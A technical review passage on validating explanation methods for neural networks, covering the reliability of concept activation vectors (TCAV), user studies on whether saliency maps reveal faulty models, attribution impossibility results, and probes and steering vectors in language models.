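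When comparing methods, Song and colleagues advise reporting the maps' total variation alongside the score, and Tomsett and colleagues advise using several tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* follows Tomsett and colleagues' advice by combining deletion, ROAR and ROAD with a check of whether the map falls on the object. However, three of these four tests remove pixels, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

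## Testing whether a concept vector means what its name says

A CAV depends on the pictures the user chose as well as on the network. It comes from a linear classifier, which returns a direction for any two sets of pictures, and naming that direction "striped" doesn't guarantee that it represents stripes. The original method's repeated runs and t-test guard only against chance. They don't detect faults that affect every run alike, and a CAV can point partly away from its concept, mix in other concepts or reflect a correlation in the data.

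### Variation between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much a CAV changes when only the random pictures change. They trained 50 CAVs for the same concept, each with a new set of $N$ random pictures, and added up the variances of the CAV's entries. As $N$ rose from 10 to 300, this total fell roughly as $1/N$, so doubling $N$ roughly halved it. The pattern held for models of images, text and tables.

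Wenkmann and Garreau found that the TCAV scores did not stabilize in the same way in most of their experiments. They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a sensitivity and so change the score.

Schnoor and colleagues model the effect for a single image. Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that an unlimited supply of pictures would give, and suppose that a CAV trained on $N$ pictures gives $\mu$ plus bell-curve noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability of a positive sign is then

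$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below $z$. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.1, this probability rises from 84% with 100 pictures to 98% with 400. If $\mu$ is zero, it stays at 50% however many pictures the user collects. Testing more images of the class may not help much either, because they all share the same CAV and their signs can flip together.

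Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the score over many runs with a modest number of pictures each. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, so the standard error of an average over $s$ independent runs is at most $0.5/\sqrt{s}$. Two runs are too few because the standard error could be as high as about 0.35. The limit falls to about 0.09 with 30 runs and 0.02 with 500.

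Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed set of pictures among several CAVs makes each one less accurate. In the example with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$, a single CAV trained on all 400 pictures gives an expected score of 0.98 for the image. Four CAVs trained on 100 pictures each give an average of 0.84, and the variance rises from 0.022 to 0.033. For an image with $\mu = 0$, splitting helps by lowering the variance from 0.25 to 0.06.

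Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the pictures and replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{s_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the sensitivity of image $i$, $m$ is the number of images, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $s_i$ if the user repeated the procedure with new pictures. Suppose one CAV gives three images ratios $s_i/\tau_i$ of 3, 0.2 and −0.1, and another CAV gives them 3, −0.1 and −0.2. The ordinary score drops from 0.67 to 0.33. With $\kappa = 1$, the graded score drops only from 0.68 to 0.63.

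Setting $\kappa = 1$ turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, under the model and assuming neither sign is favored in advance. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ reproduces the expected average of $s$ separate runs, with about a third less variance when the concept is neutral. In tests on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, the second setting closely matched the average of five runs and varied less. The ordinary score varied most. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

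Grading the votes reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. For an image with $\mu = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the number of pictures, so its variance is 0.08 instead of 0.25.

The two recommendations apply to different scores, one to the ordinary score and the other to a graded score, so they conflict less than they seem to. A user of the ordinary score can increase the number of pictures per run until the average stops changing, then add runs until the standard error is small enough. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variation depends on the layer and the implementation, so no fixed number works for every case. When the direction itself matters, as in removing a bias from a network, they recommend a single CAV trained with as many random pictures as possible.

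### Why the boundary can point the wrong way

Training a CAV on more pictures makes it more stable, but it may still point in the wrong direction. The classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which can differ from the direction in which the concept changes them.

Take a layer with two units. The concept raises the first unit's activation by 1 and leaves the second alone. Both units also share a disturbance $u$, perhaps from lighting, and each has a little noise of its own:

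$$a_1 = t + u + e_1, \qquad a_2 = u + e_2$$

$t$ is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others. Let $u$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The concept's true direction is $(1, 0)$.

Now consider a classifier that computes $a_1 + w a_2$. The averages of the two sets differ by 1 whatever $w$ is, so the classifier separates them best when the variance within each set is smallest:

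$$V(w) = (1 + w)^2 + 0.25\,(1 + w^2)$$

The derivative, $2(1 + w) + 0.5w$, is zero at $w = -0.8$. That value of $w$ lowers the variance from 1.25 to 0.45, because the second unit cancels much of the disturbance in the first. The CAV is therefore $(1, -0.8)$ before scaling, about 39 degrees from the true direction.

A tilt of this size can reverse a TCAV score. Suppose the gradient of the logit is $(0.5, 1)$ for every image. Moving along the true direction then raises the logit at a rate of 0.5, but moving along the classifier's direction changes it at a rate of $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The score is therefore 0 when it should be 1, and repeating the test with enough pictures would give the same wrong score each time.

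Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive this effect for noise at any angle. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, their pattern CAV predicts the activations from the label:

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the difference between the two sets' mean activations. In the example it is $(1, 0)$ on average, because the noise has the same mean in both sets. It also takes far less computation than training a classifier.

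Pahde and colleagues tested the method with concepts they could add to a picture themselves, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. Comparing an image's activations with and without the timestamp gives the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three of their datasets, pattern CAVs matched the true directions better than CAVs from a support vector machine did, although the support vector machine was better at detecting the concept in pictures. High accuracy on new pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that a CAV points in the right direction.

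They also trained networks on artificial birds whose species was determined by a single part, so each network had to use that part. On two of the three networks, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier CAVs did not. On the third, all the methods did equally well. But distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so a score of 0 would count as much as a score of 1.

The difference of means removes only noise unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped pictures show animals outdoors and most of the random ones don't, the difference also includes "outdoors".

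Elisha and colleagues, who also use differences of means, propose measuring how well the CAV aligns with the activations of new image segments that show the concept, and how well it aligns with the gradient of the class's logit. The second check is a doubtful test of the CAV's meaning, since an accurate CAV for a concept that the network doesn't use should score close to zero.

### Entangled concepts

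In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined how the CAV for one concept can also come to represent another. They generated pictures of small shapes with controlled colors and textures and trained networks on different versions of the data. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost the same.

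Even in the version with the weaker link, where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles", although color was not part of the class's definition. The network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used color. It didn't need red to recognize them, but red could still have raised the logit when present. Recoloring the triangles would show whether it did.

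CAVs for mutually exclusive colors often pointed in partly opposite directions. A CAV for "red" may therefore also mean "not blue" and "not green".

A CAV can also encode position. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the CAV may represent stripes on the left. In a convolutional network, a user can check this by computing the length of the vector formed by the CAV's entries at each position of the feature maps and displaying the lengths as a heatmap. Nicolson and colleagues also used this property to test whether the network's predictions depend on position, by comparing scores for "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right".

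### Layers that disagree

The user also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one to an earlier layer's activations has exactly the same effect as adding the other to a later layer's. They proved that two CAVs can be consistent only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition.

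In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, classifiers recognized stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer but not in earlier layers. To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers compared each layer's score with the average score of random CAVs in the same layer. For 14% of the concepts and classes they tested on this network, the concept's effect had the same direction in at most three quarters of the layers. On the artificial shapes, the figure was 23%.

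Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that either CAV is wrong, because different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. But a user who tests only one layer can't know whether the result holds in the others.

### A plausible result that failed the checks

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 70 pictures for each concept and trained 30 CAVs with different negative examples. The TCAV scores looked convincing because irregular forms of the signs doctors look for scored high for the malignant class, and many scores agreed across layers.

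The CAVs behind these scores were poor. With random pictures as negative examples, classifiers recognized the medical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using pictures that experts had labeled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60% to 75%. But CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared negative examples. Both may have pointed from "no visible vessels" to "visible vessels". The researchers concluded that neither set of scores could be interpreted.

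Possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, were easier to recognize, with accuracies of 80% to 90%. But "ruler" appeared to raise the malignancy score in one layer and lower it in a later one. The CAVs in those two layers differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result.

### Correlation without influence

A concept can also get a high TCAV score because it often occurs with the class. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Been Kim, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Changing only a bar's color did not change the network's prediction, yet the TCAV score for color was 1.0.

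The difference of means suggests how this can happen. If the example pictures come from the same data, 90% of the red bars and 10% of the other bars are horizontal. The CAV for "red" then contains the direction for red plus 0.8 times the direction for horizontal. If the network uses only orientation, every image has a positive sensitivity to "red", and the score is 1. Using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each set would remove the problem.

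Goyal and colleagues measure influence by intervention. The causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on the classifier's output $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

where $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to an image and leaving everything else alone. They repeated the comparison with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting the same object into some of them:

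| Concept | Share of first class with it | Share of second class with it | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The causal effect measures how much the output probability changes, whereas a TCAV score can correctly be 1 even for a small effect, if it is consistent. The first row is the strongest evidence against TCAV, but an effect on the logit can barely change the probability. If removing the color lowered a logit from 10 to 9, the probability in a two-class network would fall by less than 0.0001. Comparing the logits before and after removing the color would reveal such an effect.

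When nobody can edit the concept directly, Goyal and colleagues use a second network to generate pairs of images that differ only in the concept. The effects estimated from these pairs for the red bars were 0.02, 0.44 and 0.59, close to the true effects. The generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, so they also tested it with a meaningless concept assigned to images at random. The estimated effect was 0.003, close to the expected value of zero.

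### The choice of concept pictures

Two reasonable collections of pictures can give unrelated CAVs for the same concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for 32 concepts on two labeled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same scene classifier. The CAVs recognized their concepts well: on average, they ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for a concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (−0.02 for "rock").

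Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences between the collections. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. Part of the gap may also come from the classifiers, which tilt to cancel the noise in each collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to recognize than bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that the network first detects the bathtub and then infers the bathroom.

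Someone can also tamper with the concept images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to these images can make an important concept look irrelevant or an irrelevant one look important. The network stays the same, so testing its accuracy would not expose the manipulation. An auditor is safer collecting the concept images independently than accepting them from the developer.

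### Removing a shortcut with a CAV

If a CAV represents an unwanted feature, it should help remove that feature from the network. One method, RR-ClArC, continues training with a penalty on the square of the network's sensitivity along the CAV. Pahde and colleagues used it on a VGG-16 that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. Before the correction, 62% of the importance in the network's saliency maps fell on the timestamp. The correction lowered this to 55% with a support vector machine's CAV and to 26% with a pattern CAV. On two other networks, even the pattern CAV lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

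*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared RR-ClArC with other remedies when data were scarce and the misleading correlation was very strong. One of these was P-ClArC, which removes the CAV's direction from the activations. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but the most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data and uses no CAV.

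Both CAV methods need labels showing which images contain the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender found that manual labeling is often infeasible and that an automatic tool struggled with complex features and very unequal groups. Choosing the settings for a correction was also unreliable when the validation data contained few counterexamples.

### Checking a concept vector

The following checks cover these faults, starting with the cheapest:

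1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If it is close to 50%, the CAV has no clear meaning and its TCAV score should not be interpreted.
2. Compute the difference of means from the same pictures. If it gives a very different TCAV score, correlated noise may have tilted the classifier's boundary.
3. Train CAVs to separate one random set of pictures from another. Their scores show what chance produces in that layer, which is a better reference than assuming 0.5.
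4. Mix the concept pictures with the negative examples, assign the labels at random and train again. Accuracy on new pictures should fall to about 50%, and the scores should resemble those of the random CAVs. If accuracy stays high, look for duplicate pictures in the training and test sets.
5. Compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts. If "regular" and "irregular" point the same way, change the negative examples.
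6. Repeat the test in several layers and report all the results, including those that disagree.
7. Add, remove or recolor the concept in real images and measure the change in the class's logit. Make an edit of similar size that leaves the concept alone, so that the effect of the concept can be separated from that of an unnatural-looking picture.

The first six checks can expose a bad CAV, but a concept that only co-occurs with the class can pass all of them. If the edits in step 7 don't change the logit, a high TCAV score is not good evidence that the network uses the concept.

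## Whether explanations help people find faulty models

A saliency map can depend on the model's weights and mark the right pixels, yet still not help the person looking at it. Many people want a map so they can tell whether something is wrong with the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this use in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They built models with known faults, checked whether the maps revealed the faults, and asked people to judge the models.

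### Four planted faults

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the maps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Pasted all birds onto a sky and all dogs onto a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | Swapped "bird" and "dog" for 10% of the training images | Maps looked much like those from correct labels |
| Lost weights | Replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random numbers, from the last layer down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods did not respond to the later layers |
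| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other images | Maps looked similar to those of a network trained on clothes |

The network trained on misleading backgrounds had clearly learned the shortcut, because it gave the matching answer for 97% of backgrounds shown without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with a mask marking only the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08, perhaps because squaring leaves most pixels close to zero.

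In a second comparison, the researchers weighted the mask by each method's own map of the empty background, and all the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. This comparison is too easy, because an edge detector would draw the same background with or without a dog in front of it and so would also score well.

The maps for the mislabeled images had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The network may not have learned every wrong label, so similar maps could be accurate, but they still wouldn't help anyone find the errors. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the model's error on a given image, looked more promising. In a small trial, a person going through the training images in order of estimated influence would have had to check 11% of them on average.

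The clothing images show how misleading a visual check can be. A viewer would see the outline of a shirt in the gradient maps from both a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had an SSIM of 0.70, but their rank correlation was 0.001.

### Judging a dog-breed classifier

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people for the user study through a university mailing list. Most had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dogs at a time, each with the predicted breed and a map. They then rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

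One model was sound, another had a random last layer, a third was trained on random labels, and a fourth had learned to recognize dog breeds by the image backgrounds, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. In the last condition, the sound model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because it named the wrong breeds. They also rejected the model with the random last layer and the one facing unknown breeds because of their predictions. Only the background shortcut required them to rely on the maps. These are the average ratings:

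| Map shown | Sound model | Model that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the faulty model scored slightly higher than the sound one.

No group judged the models without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognize the dogs. Someone judging a model in an unfamiliar field could not do that.

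### Faults that nobody suspects

A shortcut that fills the whole background is hard to miss. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used less obvious shortcuts to test whether explanations could reveal a fault that the user had not thought of. Their training images were hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, and they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class. In one experiment, only the x-rays of children before puberty had the tag.

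To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers took images that it assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class $j$ that went with it:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\text{class}(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; \text{class}(x) \ne j\big]$$

They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then used SSIM to compare maps in three ways:

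- **Known signal:** the faulty network's map of an image with the signal, compared with a mask of the signal alone. A high value means that the map finds the signal.
- **Cause for concern:** the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that someone who never looks at an image with the signal gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value means that the sound network's map looks just as suspicious.

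The results for the hand x-rays were:

| Signal and measure | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag, but none reliably revealed the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at revealing the tag and also the most prone to false alarms. A method that highlights every sharp edge would produce this pattern, because it would outline the tag whether or not the network used it.

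The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. The researchers' rule of thumb is that an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three of the methods the maps of the faulty and sound networks differed. But two sound networks trained separately would also have somewhat different maps, and the study doesn't report how different. A user with only one model couldn't make the comparison anyway.

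TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested them as concepts. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and other parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and sound networks. With only six such concepts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps. Finding concepts automatically with ACE would not have solved the problem, since its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

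Influence functions had the same limitation as TCAV. For an image with the tag, the training images that most influenced a faulty network tended to have the tag too, but the user would have to pick such an image and notice that the training images shared the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible misleading signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

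| Shown with the predictions | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations still lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, but influence functions lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so part of the effect may be general caution.

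### Information that people miss

People may miss a fault because the explanation contains no sign of it or because they don't notice the sign. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) by replacing the person with a program. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. They tested this classifier on explanations from 60 networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

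| Signal | Saliency maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% | 74% |

Even when an image lacked the signal, the program was right 84% to 90% of the time if the image belonged to the class that normally had it. The maps therefore contained evidence that people would often have missed.

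Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the measures in the 2022 study. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known signal and perfect maps scored 1.000, so the measure barely separated useless maps from ideal ones. This objection depends on how SSIM is calculated. Adebayo and colleagues, however, found a similarity near zero between two images of random noise. The SSIM formula contains small constants, which may have dominated the result if the noise in Cardozo and colleagues' maps was weak.

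The program also learned from thousands of correctly labeled maps, which no user has. They all involved the same signal, so the program was not really detecting an unknown fault. Its success proves that the maps contain information about the fault, but not that a doctor with one model could find it.

### When no reader could succeed

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, do not provide the information needed to answer some questions.

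They treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behavior near the input, such as "Does the output rise if this feature increases slightly?" The user sees the attributions and answers by some rule. The sensitivity of the rule is its lowest probability of answering "yes" among models for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "no" among models for which "no" is correct. For any rule based only on the attributions, the theorem states that

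$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A person who ignores the explanation and says "yes" with probability $q$ already reaches $q + (1 - q) = 1$.

The theorem has two further conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to allow different behavior near the input while the rest of the function compensates, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if the method averages over many, must lie outside the region the question is about.

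Functions of a single feature show why the theorem holds. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever values the function takes elsewhere.

| Function | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5x - x$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $0.5x^2 - x$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $0.5x^3 - x$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A slight increase in $x$ lowers the first output and raises the third. Since their attributions are identical, any rule that uses only attributions must treat the two functions alike, so it can't do better than random guessing on this pair. Similarly, $x^3 - x$ has a slope of 2 but an attribution of 0, the same as a model that ignores the feature, so someone looking for a shortcut could not tell the two apart by their attributions. With more features, linearity lets the same argument apply to each feature of a model that adds up a separate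 function of each one.

The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It gives slopes correctly, though it may be wrong about larger changes. The theorem also describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients will mislead people about most trained networks. But a user who has only the attributions cannot tell whether the model is one of the bad cases.

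### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the model itself. In the example, evaluating the model at $x = 1$ and $x = 1.01$ shows that the first output falls by 0.005 and the third rises by about 0.005, which users could not learn from the attribution.

Harder questions take more queries. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one corner of an image can alter the diagnosis, and 1% of the allowed changes do. The probability that 500 random changes all leave the diagnosis the same is $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 1%.

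The 2022 study is a good example of testing a model directly. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and counted how many answers changed, which showed that their networks relied on it. Anyone who suspects the tag can run the same test without an explanation, but they have to think of the tag first.

### Shortcuts that maps did expose

Saliency maps have sometimes helped people find faulty models, such as the classifier that relied on a watermark to recognize horse pictures. Delzer and Bender list similar faults in medicine, including a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers specific to each hospital and cancer detectors that relied on how a laboratory stained its samples.

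The watermark was an easy shortcut to find because it was visible and common enough that someone looking through maps for the class "horse" would soon come across it. This fits the 2022 study's advice to use images that contain the signal and explain the class that goes with it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program that groups similar maps, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. But Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may not correspond to any spot a map could highlight.

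We can't tell from such success stories how often people looked at maps and missed a fault. A highlighted feature may also be misleading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the label. A suspicious highlight is therefore a good reason to edit the image and query the model, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

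### Warning of individual errors

A doctor may want to know whether a particular diagnosis is wrong rather than whether the model has a general fault. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested saliency maps for this purpose on chest x-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, which supplied the training data, and from hospitals at Stanford and in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the weight test, as its maps had a correlation of only 0.03 with the originals after the researchers randomized the last layer of their convolutional network.

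For every finding the network reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers 60% of the image and gets 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. They also measured the network's confidence by how far the logit was from the decision threshold. The table gives the probability that a correct finding scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

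| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The researchers then built an error detector from confidence measures at the first hospital and added $E$ to it. Adding $E$ did not improve the detector by more than 0.011 at any hospital. It made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi, because predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi.

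One reason is that the map and the score come from the same numbers. This network averages each final feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages. In the notation used earlier for Grad-CAM, and before negative values become zero, its logit is

$$S_c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. The cells of the map add up to the logit apart from that constant. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it is not a second opinion on whether the evidence is strong enough.

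The summary $E$ is crude, since a radiologist might notice that the map highlights the wrong lung. But across 520 findings, the map's brightest point fell inside the marked area only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. A doctor who dismissed every diagnosis whose map highlighted the wrong place would reject many correct ones.

### Doctors as readers

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' impressions of a system, but the maps' effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with improvements in subjective and objective measures.

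The review rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that standard, the lung-scan experiment with three radiologists is weak evidence that Grad-CAM improves accuracy.

Readers can trust a faulty model or distrust a sound one. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half of them trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. This figure alone doesn't prove that the explanations caused the trust, since people may also believe a diagnosis that comes without one. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), five of seven radiologists fully distrusted a model and the other two tended to distrust it. They complained that its maps were too broad and often off target, but these faults don't establish that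 the diagnoses were wrong.

Some people may not know what kind of explanation they are looking at. Participants in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognizes genetic syndromes from faces, used the terms for saliency maps and for scores of whole facial regions interchangeably. People in the caption study also did little better than chance, at 52%.

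### Separating the two failures

A developer can combine these designs to find out whether the method or the reader is at fault. The developer first trains several sound networks and several with a planted fault like the one they fear, then tests whether a program can tell the two groups' explanations apart, as in Cardozo and colleagues' experiment. If it can't, the method is probably unsuitable for this fault, though a better program might still succeed.

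If the program succeeds, the next step is to show the same explanations to the people who will use them, and only the predictions to a comparison group. The faulty networks should classify the images shown correctly, because otherwise participants could reject them without looking at the explanations. If the group with explanations does no better, the explanations contain the information but people aren't using it. Training or a clearer display might then help, but neither could help if a method produced the same map for a sound model and a faulty one.

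## The same controls applied to language models

Researchers who study language models use several of the same methods and face the same question of whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Like an image classifier, it computes its answer through layers of activations, so researchers can look for concepts in those activations.

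### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. To build one for refusal, for example, a researcher collects texts that refuse a request and texts that don't, records one layer's activations and trains the classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is effectively a CAV. Some researchers instead find a direction by subtracting one set's mean activations from the other's, as in a pattern CAV.

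To read the concept off, the researcher measures how far a token's activations $h$ extend along the direction $v$. To steer the model, the researcher adds the direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. TCAV considers only an infinitely small step along $v$, while steering takes a large one and lets the model continue writing.

The idea seems to have more than one origin. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) credits probes to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work, published a year before TCAV. For steering by addition, it cites later work on language models, not TCAV. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) does cite Kim and colleagues, along with Alain and Bengio, for the idea that models store concepts along linear directions.

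Detecting a concept with its vector is less reliable than a heatmap suggests. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror in which the vectors for "animal" and "person" both highlight the dog. On one image collection, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of those that didn't. Using only the strongest activations improved detection.

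Shafran and Geva asked when a direction that detects a concept can also control it. They tested 50 concepts on four language models and measured how fast the probability of words expressing the concept rises as the activations move along $v$. This is the same kind of derivative as TCAV's sensitivity, and it is a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)$$

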